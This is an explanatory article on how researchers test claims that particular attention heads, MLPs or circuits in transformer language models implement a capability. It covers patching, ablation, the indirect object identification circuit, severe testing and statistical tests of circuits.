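# Testing claims about which parts of an AI model implement a capability

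## What a localisation claim is and how researchers test one

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to work out how the network produces its outputs. Many of its findings are localisation claims, which are claims that a named component, or set of components, implements a particular capability, such as adding two numbers or keeping track of who gave what to whom in a sentence. Researchers test these claims mostly by intervention, which means switching the named components off, or overwriting their outputs, and measuring the effect on the capability.

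### The parts of a transformer

The networks are mostly transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that much later work on localisation relies on. The description centres on the residual stream, a running vector for each token position. Every layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The stream carries information between layers but does no processing of its own. After the final layer, the model converts the stream at the last position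 into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's logit. A higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability of coming next.

The first half of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head gives weight to certain earlier tokens (it "attends" to them), reads from their streams and writes to the stream of the current token. The second half, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), is a bank of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and their outputs add up, so a researcher can delete one head's contribution and keep the others. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers have studied more than almost any other, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

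Attention heads and neurons are not necessarily the natural units of a model's computation, even though they are easy to switch off. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated features. A claim that a head performs some function can therefore be true even if the head also does other work.

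### Capabilities, tasks and circuits

A capability is something a model can do across a range of inputs. Experiments measure capabilities indirectly, through tasks. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) defines a task as a set of inputs with their correct answers, together with a score for the model's output.

The best-known example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model receives "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", called the logit difference, which is positive when the model gives "Mary" the higher probability.

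How well a model appears to perform a capability depends on the task used to test it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that introduced IOI, found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, although it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, had the same model generate its most likely continuation and counted 92% correct. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. These figures are compatible because the sentences and the scoring differ, but a claim about "identifying indirect objects" is broader than any one of them can support.

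A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers propose as the part of a model that performs a task. It cannot run by itself because its components take inputs from the rest of the network. To test what the circuit does alone, researchers must decide what to replace the rest of the network with.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means removing a component's contribution by replacing its output. There are three common replacements.

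- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, since later layers may depend on the component's usual average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference inputs. It erases whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the component produced on some other input, so that the component only takes values it could really have taken.

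The reference inputs matter as much as the method. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, keeping the IOI sentence templates so that the grammar stayed intact. Every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name was repeated, which is a large part of the solution.

Activation patching copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the method as three runs, which go as follows for the IOI sentence.

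1. Clean run. The researcher gives the model "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and saves the output of every head. The right answer is "Mary".
2. Corrupted run. The researcher changes the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to". The right answer is now "John", and the logit difference (still "Mary" minus "John") turns negative.
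3. Patched run. The researcher gives the model the corrupted sentence again, but overwrites the output of one head with the value saved from the clean run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.

If the third run shifts the answer back towards "Mary", the head carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. Zhang and Nanda express the shift as a fraction of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.5 in the patched run. Patching the head has then restored 1.5 out of 6, or a quarter of the gap.

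Patching only finds components that handle the difference between the two sentences. A head that detects that the next word should be a person's name does the same thing in both, so patching will not find it. The choice of corrupted sentence also determines which difference the experiment traces. In the pair above, both the correct name and its position change. If the researcher had instead swapped the names throughout ("When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to"), the correct answer would again be "John", but it would still be the first name in the sentence, so patching would trace the name's identity but not its position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list several such variants for IOI in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and warn that patching results hold only for the inputs tested.

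The direction of copying also matters. Copying a component's clean output into a corrupted run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted output into a clean run, which is a form of resample ablation, tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests can give opposite answers. If the right output needs two heads working together, corrupting either head destroys the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either head is enough on its own, restoring one brings the output back, but corrupting one changes nothing, so a researcher who only corrupts heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

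Zhang and Nanda also showed that the way the input is corrupted can change which heads a test identifies. When they swapped the repeated name, patched one head at a time and scored the results by logit difference, they identified only one of three heads that Wang and colleagues had placed at the end of the IOI circuit. When they corrupted the name with random noise instead, they identified a different set of heads, and one head that helps with the task appeared to harm it. They suspect that the noise puts the model into states it never reaches on real text.

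For a whole circuit the usual measure is faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with the rest of the model ablated, reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the score (here the logit difference), C the circuit, N the full model, and ∅ the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing beyond the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model's score. Values above 1 are possible. Some components lower the score, and a circuit that leaves them out can do better at the task than the model does while being a worse account of how the model does it.

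### The indirect object identification circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, tried to explain the whole route from the names in the sentence to the answer. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They then worked backwards from the output, mainly using path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's effect only on chosen later components. They identified 26 heads in seven classes, which together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

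| Class of heads | Role in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" |
|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Previous Token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went" |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so produce the same signal by another route |
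| S-Inhibition (4 heads) | At the end of the sentence, pass the signal on and turn the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name Mover (3 heads) | At the end of the sentence, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover (2 heads) | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover (8 heads) | Copy the name when the Name Movers are missing |

The evidence for the individual roles varies in strength. It is good for the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues fed names through these heads in isolation and found the same name among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They say they skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction heads for lack of time. They also left the MLPs out of their account, although ablating every MLP after the first layer stops the model from doing the task.

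When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, unexpectedly took over the copying. Researchers now call this self-repair. Because of it, ablating heads can leave performance almost unchanged even when the model normally relies on them.

To judge the circuit as a whole they proposed three criteria, and later work has borrowed from them heavily.

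They measured faithfulness as the plain difference between the full model's score and the circuit's, without the empty-circuit baseline used in the later, normalised formula. The full model's mean logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's score. The normalised formula would give the same 87% only if the empty circuit, meaning the fully ablated model, scored zero. If it scored 1, the result would be 82%.

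A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses. If a model ran two identical circuits in parallel, and either was enough on its own, a researcher who found only one would measure perfect faithfulness while missing half the mechanism. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and check whether the two scores stay close. Wang and colleagues found that the scores stayed close when they removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, the scores differed by as much as 3.09, which is most of the original score of 3.56.

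Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to its performance. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. Once those were removed, also removing the head itself changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference in every case. This threshold is low, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

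The researchers also built a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative heads and kept only two heads each from the Duplicate Token and Induction classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so the faithfulness test did not reveal that it was missing parts. Removing heads at random or one class at a time did reveal this, but under the deliberate search both circuits did about equally badly.

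Shi and colleagues later found that the circuit passes none of their three strictest tests, but it remains a standard reference point. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads but credits the work to the wrong laboratory.

### Falsification and severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. One genuine counterexample is logically enough to refute a universal statement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he accepted that a single conflicting result never suffices in practice, because the observation itself may be biased or mismeasured. He also held that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand", since a theory that its defenders can adjust to fit any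 result is never at risk of being refuted.

Popper never fully worked out what makes one test more demanding than another. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) sets two conditions for data to count as evidence for a claim. The data must agree with the claim, and the claim must have passed what she calls a severe test, one that it would very probably have failed, or passed less well, if it were false. Most weak evidence meets only the first condition. In one of her examples, a single white swan fits the claim that 90% of swans are white and refutes the rival claim that all swans are black. It still hardly tests the 90% claim, because the same bird would fit almost any other percentage.

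The IOI circuit's faithfulness score is consistent with the claim that its 26 heads perform the task. But the score was a poor test of whether those heads are the whole mechanism, because a circuit with at least ten fewer heads scored no worse. The deliberate search for damaging sets was a much more severe test of this, and the circuit failed it.

Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should make it choose wrongly more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence instead mentioned John, the name already repeated, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. Because the prediction could have failed, its success supports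 the claim that the model detects repeated names. It provides little evidence about which heads detect them, since any other set of heads that did so would have led to the same prediction.

How strongly a passed test supports a localisation claim depends on how strict the test was, meaning how likely a false claim was to fail it. It also depends on whether the researchers would have rejected the claim over a single counterexample or judged it by a threshold fixed in advance, and on which cases they tried and who chose them.

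## What each kind of claim predicts and what would contradict it

The claim "head H implements capability C" can't be tested strictly until it is clear which results would contradict it. Researchers use it to mean at least six things: that H contributes to C, that C needs H, that H is enough for C, that H is the only part with this property, that H plays a particular role in C, or that every model of some kind has a head like H. A result that contradicts one of these claims may not contradict the others.

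Published papers often don't make clear which kind of claim they are making. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the kind of causal evidence implied by the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the kind each claim's method could provide. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% implied stronger evidence than the method could provide. Typically, a paper used an activation patching result to support a claim about "the circuit" for a task, or about a head that "performs" it. Language models did most of the classification, and they took words such as "encodes" at face value, although many researchers use them loosely. The figure falls to 47.0% if the most conventional phrases are not counted as overclaims. Joshi and colleagues warn against reading either number as a measure of how reliable the findings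 are.

### What the six claims rule out

| Claim | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| H contributes to C | Changing H's output changes performance under at least some conditions | No change under any replacement, on any relevant input, even with likely substitutes ablated too |
| H is necessary for C | C fails when the researcher ablates H | The model still does the task without H |
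| H is sufficient for C | C survives when H alone stays intact | C fails although H is intact |
| H is the only such part | Every set of components that passes the same test includes H | A set without H passes the test |
| H plays role R in C | H does R on new inputs, and changing H has the effects that R implies | H does something else on those inputs, or changing it has effects that R cannot explain |
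| Every model of kind K has a head like H | A search of further models of kind K finds such a head in each | One model of kind K has C but no such head |

Contribution is the weakest of these claims and the hardest to contradict. Seeing no change after ablating H is not enough, because another component may produce the same effect without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses an example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, so the bottle would still break if either rock were removed. Similarly, if two neurons each pushed a third close to its maximum, ablating either one would change the third very little. Self-repair in the IOI circuit is like a variant of the example in which one rock arrives first, because a second component takes over only when the first is ablated.

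It is unclear how often this hides a real contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components compensated for about 70% of an ablation's effect, leaving 30% visible. In the IOI circuit, self-repair left very little visible. Mueller also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had found an exact tie of the Suzy-and-Billy kind in a large language model, and that parallel contributions usually add together. So a null result from one ablation is some evidence against a contribution but does not refute it. The evidence is stronger if the researcher still sees no effect after also ablating the likely substitutes or, as Mueller recommends, after forcing H to be active on inputs where it is normally inactive.

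A component can also contribute to a step of the computation without measurably affecting the answer. Mueller reexamined an earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small open model. The circuit included a feature (a direction in the model's activations) that promotes the next number, but nothing in the circuit fed into it. Mueller then scored other features by their effect on this one, instead of on the model's answer, and found earlier features that detect numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Anyone who claims that H contributes therefore has to specify what it contributes to.

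A claim that H is necessary is contradicted if the model can still do the task without H, but the result can depend on how H is removed and which inputs are tested. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that appeared unnecessary for retrieving memories in several studies, although activity there can be sufficient to retrieve one. Those studies showed that the area is dispensable under the conditions they tested, but it may still be important under others.

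Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary ablation results do not establish necessity. Necessity, they say, is a counterfactual claim about a particular input (without H, this output would have been different), and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies what stays fixed when H is removed. Mueller sees less of a problem, because researchers control every part of a network and can easily obtain counterfactuals. The disagreement seems fairly narrow. Anyone can run the same prompt again with H ablated and look at the output, but that won't show whether zero, an average or a value from another prompt is the right stand-in for H's absence. A claim that C needs H is testable if it specifies the inputs and the ablation. Otherwise, its defenders can always blame the ablation for a result that contradicts it.

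A claim that a component is sufficient can be tested by restoring its clean output in a corrupted run or by ablating everything else, and the two tests can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer turns the combination into "Prize". If a researcher runs the model on random words and pastes in the neuron's clean output, the model predicts "Prize" again, so the neuron passes the restoration test. But that clean output already includes the result of the head's work, and with the head ablated the neuron would no longer receive the combination. Late components pass restoration tests easily because their outputs include the results of more of the model's earlier computation.

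Finding one other part that implements the capability would contradict the claim that H is the only one, but failing to find another, however many times, can't prove the claim. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching finds a circuit that can perform the task. Calling it "the circuit" implies that there is no other. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, part of an online framework for judging such claims, recommends writing "a circuit" and naming the procedure that found it.

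According to the same framework, papers most often go beyond their evidence when they make claims about roles. A causal effect is enough to show that head 9.9 is in the IOI circuit, but calling it a Name Mover also requires evidence that it copies names, for instance from its weights or its behaviour on other inputs. Inferring a role from an effect is a familiar fallacy in animal research too. If a brain circuit controls aggression, manipulating it will alter aggressive behaviour. But *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* warns that a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the circuit controls aggression, since many other things could link the manipulation to the behaviour.

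The exact wording of a claim about a component's role affects what evidence would contradict it. McDougall and colleagues concluded that the "main role" of L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small is copy suppression, which means lowering the probability of a word that has already appeared. Their account covers 76.9% of the head's measured impact. The remaining 23.1% is compatible with "main role" but would contradict a claim that the head does nothing else. Mechanistic Validity objects that "main role" extends the claim beyond the inputs tested.

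Claims about every model of a kind need evidence from several models. Olsson and colleagues strengthened the case for induction heads in 2022 by finding them in more than one model family, while much of the work on IOI concerns a single model. A model that has the capability without the head would contradict the general claim, but only if the researcher defined in advance what counts as the same kind of head. Otherwise someone can nearly always find a head that is similar enough.

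### Claims that cannot fail

Some claims are worded so that no result could contradict them. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability* gives the example of a researcher who defines the circuit for subject–verb agreement as whatever components score above chance on a test of subject–verb agreement. Suppose the method returns heads A, B and C, and a colleague ablates all three without affecting agreement. The researcher can reply that the circuit also includes D, and then add E if ablating all four has no effect either. Because a negative result only changes the list of components, a positive result is no evidence for the claim, which has never faced what Mayo calls a severe test.

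Researchers can use a method's output as a list of candidates, but it is a mistake to treat that list as a finding that the next experiment might confirm. *Certified Circuits (2026)* cites work from 2025 in which one widely used discovery method returned markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrased the prompts. If the claim is about whatever the method finds, each paraphrase changes what the claim is about.

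The claim "the circuit is real unless ablation fails" is also hard to contradict. A large enough circuit almost never fails, and the researcher can keep adding components until the circuit is the whole model. Mechanistic Validity contrasts this with a claim that specifies a component, a measurement and a result that would contradict it. The claim is that the MLP the paper labels layer 8 in GPT-2 small is a primary site for subject–verb agreement. The test swaps information between sentences inside that MLP and counts how often the verb changes as predicted. The claim is rejected if the score does not beat a random baseline by at least 0.10 in at least two of three repetitions, on 200 sentences kept out of the search.

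Researchers can also shield a claim from contradiction by weakening it after the stronger version has failed, for example by changing "the only circuit" to "a circuit" or "necessary" to "contributes". Weakening a claim in response to evidence is good practice, provided that the paper also reports the failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation (2026)*, a study of small transformers, gives a reason for setting numerical thresholds beforehand: a claim that misses its threshold cannot then be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

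Visualisations are even harder to refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation (2026)* reports that Leavitt and Morcos criticised attention heatmaps and similar displays for describing what a model does without making any claim that could turn out to be false. *Evaluating Explanations (2025)* uses a definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi that would exclude such accounts, because it counts an explanation as valid mechanistic interpretability only if it yields testable predictions.

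### Four tests of the same heads

The distinctions in the table would matter little if heads that passed one test usually passed the others. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, a preprint by a single researcher, Quirke (2026) used four tests to check this for attention heads in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral). The questions came in five families of 25 each: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits (such as odd or even), dates, and clock times. Quirke calls each of the 15 combinations of model and family a cell.

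1. Necessity. Quirke set each head's output to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. For each cell he selected five heads whose removal hurt that family more than the others.
2. Decodability. A simple classifier tried to read the kind of question from the selected heads' outputs.
3. Same-prompt repair. Quirke zeroed the heads and then put their original outputs back, either at the positions of the prompt or at those of the answer, to see how much of the damage disappeared.
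4. Cross-prompt transfer. Quirke copied a head's output from a source question into a target question that asked for the opposite operation. If the head carries the operation in reusable form, the model's answer should switch towards what the source operation would give.

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case for transfer. The questions took the form "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?", with "before" replacing "after" for subtraction. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which reduces its probability to about 15% of the original value. The largest drop in any control family was 0.486 nats, which leaves about 62%. The leading head, L0H0, also passed the repair test. Restoring its output at prompt positions undid 82% of the damage from ablating it, compared with 6% at answer positions.

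Quirke then moved L0H0's output from an addition question into a subtraction question. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209 nats, which on its own looks like a successful transfer of addition. But in a control where both questions asked for the same operation, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose more, by 1.338 nats.

In the control, the target question already asks for the operation that the source would supply, so a head that carried only the operation would have contributed nothing new. Something else in the head's output must have raised the source answer, and it could account for the whole 1.209 rise, so that rise is not evidence that L0H0 carries the instruction to add. The head may still carry some trace of the operation, because a large general effect could hide a small specific one. Quirke concludes that the patch moved broad context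 from the source prompt, and notes that answers in impossible formats also became more likely. This is plausible because L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head can read only the raw token vectors.

Other cells failed more clearly. L0H5, a Llama head for digit questions, repaired all of its own damage at prompt positions, but moving its output changed the source answer by only 0.001 nats. Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that passed the repair test at prompt positions, and none produced a clean transfer.

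The decodability results are weaker evidence than the others. The classifier identified the question family from the selected heads' outputs with 76% to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well. Information about the question is apparently available in many places, so being able to decode it from a head is little evidence that the head matters.

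The study has substantial gaps. Quirke ran the full transfer test with matched controls in only about 8 of the 15 cells, and not all of the main transfer results have confidence intervals. With 25 questions per family, the difference between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise, but the argument depends only on the control having moved about as much.

A more serious concern is that the transfer test may not have been able to detect a reusable operation in these heads. Quirke's positive controls, which are cases with a known effect, had mixed results. Adding a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that left the task unstated raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, the same vector never changed the answer. The head transfers were all of this second, harder kind. Quirke also trained a tiny transformer three times on addition and subtraction.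 In one run it formed a compact internal state for the operation, and the method overrode the prompt in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. But that state was in the residual stream, not in an attention head. The failed transfers therefore do not show that the heads lack a portable operation.

Quirke also tested two-step calculations, such as (a + b) × c, in Qwen. The choice between plus and minus was easy to read from the residual stream, but adding the corresponding direction never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. An attempt to repeat this in Llama failed checks made before the intervention began, so Quirke counts it as no evidence either way. The two-step result therefore comes from Qwen alone.

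### Whether transfer is a fair demand

A claim that certain heads are necessary for Qwen to get clock times right predicts that it will make more errors without them. It predicts nothing about what their output would do in another prompt, so a failure to transfer doesn't contradict it. A head could maintain context that every later step relies on and still be useless in any other prompt. Quirke accepts this and treats transfer as evidence for a separate, stronger claim.

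Quirke uses "necessary" to mean only that removing the heads reliably does damage, which is closer to "contributes" in the table. The five heads selected for arithmetic in Llama count as a clean case, even though the correct answer keeps about 85% of its original probability when they are removed (a drop of 0.166 nats in log-probability).

Transfer is a fairer test of a role, but only if the role is specific enough to predict what should transfer. A head that signals which operation to perform should carry "add" into a subtraction question. A head that does the addition should instead carry the sum, so the source answer should rise even when both questions ask for addition. The same-computation control therefore counts against the first role for L0H0 but not, by itself, against the second. The evidence against the second role is that impossible answers also rose and that the head acts before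 the answer begins.

Even a correct role claim can fail this test. If the instruction to add depends on two components together, moving only one of them may have no effect. Quirke moved all five selected heads at once in some cells, and the result was no better. Quirke did not try moving MLPs or combinations that included heads outside the selected sets.

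## Statistical tests against random circuits

Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference, but this faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing how close an arbitrary set of components would come. Random circuits can score above zero. The ones *Query Circuits* (2025) built for two collections of multiple-choice questions, MMLU and ARC Challenge, scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on its faithfulness scale.

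In 2024 Shi and colleagues developed statistical hypothesis tests for claims about circuits. Such a test starts from a null hypothesis, which the researcher provisionally assumes is true. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. When the p-value falls below a chosen significance level, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher retains it, but has not shown that it is true.

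Three of their five tests are strict and check whether the circuit meets an ideal. The other two are flexible and compare it with random circuits. In all five, a circuit is a set of edges (connections between heads, MLPs, the input and the output), and its complement is the rest of the model.

### The strict tests

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the full model. For each prompt, let Δ be the circuit's score minus the model's score. The null hypothesis is

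H₀: |P(Δ > 0) − 1/2| < ε

The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the model on about half of all prompts, within a tolerance ε. Shi and colleagues set ε to 0.1, so anything between 40% and 60% counts as equivalent. The test statistic is the distance between one half and the observed share of prompts on which the circuit outscores the model, and the circuit passes if the test does not reject the null hypothesis. Because the test ignores the size of the differences, a circuit that scored slightly below the model on every prompt would fail, while one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

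The independence test checks whether removing the circuit removes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, the complement's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on the same prompt, and this is the null hypothesis. The test statistic is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of association that also detects nonlinear relationships. To obtain a p-value, the researcher shuffles the model's scores among the prompts many times, which breaks any real association, and counts how often the shuffled data give a higher HSIC than the real data. The circuit again passes if the null hypothesis is retained. A pass doesn't prove that the model can't do the task without the circuit, because a complement that got the same high score on every prompt would also be independent of the model.

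The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by removing one edge at a time and measuring the average absolute change in the circuit's score, δ. To decide whether a change is large, one would like to compare it with the changes caused by useless edges, but nobody knows in advance which edges those are. Shi and colleagues therefore add a random path from input to output to the circuit, assume that the path is useless, remove one of its new edges and record the change. They repeat this 10,000 times for each of the two GPT-2 circuits and 1,000 times for the others. For an edge e of the circuit, the null hypothesis is

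H₀: P(δ(e) > δ(random added edge)) > q*, with q* = 0.9

The statistic is the share of the random added edges that e outdoes. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that e is unnecessary, and a circuit with even one unnecessary edge fails the test. Because testing many edges produces some rejections by chance, the researchers divide the significance level by the number of edges tested (the Bonferroni correction).

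Shi and colleagues remove each edge with the rest of the circuit in place, so an edge will look unnecessary if another edge does the same work. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, first removed other heads.

### The flexible tests

The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit is unusually faithful compared with random circuits. Shi and colleagues measure faithfulness here as a distance between the circuit's scores and the model's, so lower is better. They build each random circuit by following random paths from the input to the output until it has a chosen number of edges. The null hypothesis is

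H₀: P(candidate is more faithful than a random circuit) < q*

The statistic is the share of sampled random circuits that the candidate beats. This time, the candidate passes only if the null hypothesis is rejected.

With their settings of 100 random circuits, q* = 0.9 and a 5% significance level, a candidate has to beat at least 96 of the random circuits. A candidate exactly on the borderline would beat each random circuit with probability 0.9, so it would beat 90 on average. By luck, it would beat 95 or more with probability 0.058, which is just over 5%, and 96 or more with probability 0.024.

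A circuit that is better than 95% of all random circuits can easily fail by chance, since it would reach 96 wins in only 44% of such experiments. One that is better than 98% would reach 96 wins in about 95% of them. With 28 or fewer random circuits, no candidate could pass, because even a borderline one would beat all 28 with probability 0.9²⁸, or 0.052.

*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), which proposes a faster way of finding circuits, adopted the sufficiency test with q* = 0.8 and repeated the random sampling 10 times. If that means ten random circuits per comparison, even a circuit that beat all ten would have a p-value of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so no circuit could have reached the 5% significance level.

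Partial necessity applies the same idea to removal. The null hypothesis is

H₀: P(removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit) ≤ q*

The statistic is the share of random circuits whose removal does less damage than removing the candidate does, and the candidate passes if the test rejects the null hypothesis. Researchers can draw the random circuits only from edges outside the candidate, or from the whole model, in which case the circuits may contain some of the edges that matter.

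Both flexible tests become harder to pass as the random circuits grow. A large random circuit may contain every edge of the candidate, and should then be about as faithful. If 20% of the random circuits contain the whole candidate, even a good candidate can be expected to beat only the other 80%, so Shi and colleagues suggest setting q* no higher than 80%.

### Results for six circuits

The study covered six circuits that other researchers had published. Two are synthetic. They were made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of tokens that are an "x". The other four circuits come from trained models. The induction circuit, in a two-layer transformer, completes repeated text (after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" comes "ley"). The docstring circuit,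 in a four-layer transformer, predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The IOI and greater-than circuits are both in GPT-2 small. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts on which it outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
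| Tracr, both | Pass (scores identical to the model's) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass, but see below |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

In the original paper, the caption of the results table describes a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, but the text and appendices make clear that a tick is a pass. In these three tests, a pass means that the null hypothesis was retained.

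Two of the passes need qualifying. The equivalence test could not be run on the Tracr circuits because the circuit and the model score the same on every prompt, so they count as passing by design. The main text says the docstring circuit passes minimality, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of the docstring circuit's edges could be distinguished from the random ones. The main text also says that a few of the docstring circuit's edges can be removed without reducing faithfulness.

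The two GPT-2 circuits contain many more unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues removed edges one at a time, starting with the least important, and could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about 50% of the greater-than circuit's without making either less faithful. The IOI circuit's faithfulness rose and fell as they removed edges, which they attribute partly to heads that make the right answer less likely.

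All four trained circuits did much better on the flexible tests. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30%. Removing any of the four also did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from its complement. The docstring circuit no longer passed this removal test when the random circuits were drawn from the whole model.

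These 2024 results cover toy transformers and a 2019 model, so they provide little evidence about circuits that anyone would propose for a current system. They do show how the tests differ, since the same IOI circuit fails all three strict tests and passes both flexible ones. Both outcomes are compatible with a circuit that contains much of what the model uses but includes some unnecessary edges and omits other parts that help.

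### Who bears the burden of proof

In the flexible tests, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit does not stand out from random circuits, so the candidate passes only if the data reject that hypothesis. In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the candidate is ideal, so it passes unless the data reject that hypothesis. A candidate tested on very little data will therefore tend to fail the flexible tests and pass the strict ones.

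In the equivalence test with a tolerance of 0.1, a circuit that outscores the model on 65% of prompts is outside the permitted range, but it can still pass if the test uses too few prompts. On 20 prompts it would typically outscore the model on 13, which gives a p-value of about 0.44, so the null hypothesis is retained and the circuit passes. On 1,000 prompts it would outscore the model on about 650 and fail, with a p-value below 0.001. Even the IOI circuit, which outscored the model on 24% of prompts, would probably have passed on a set of 20, because 5 out of 20 gives a p-value of about 0.13. With six prompts or fewer, no circuit can fail, even if the model outscores it on every prompt.

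A Type II error is a failure to reject a false null hypothesis, and a test's power is its probability of avoiding that error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study Type II error for the equivalence and independence tests. But they describe passing a strict test as strong evidence for a circuit, which is true only if the test had enough power to reject a bad circuit. In Mayo's terms, a test on 20 prompts is not severe, because a circuit well outside the tolerance would very probably have passed too.

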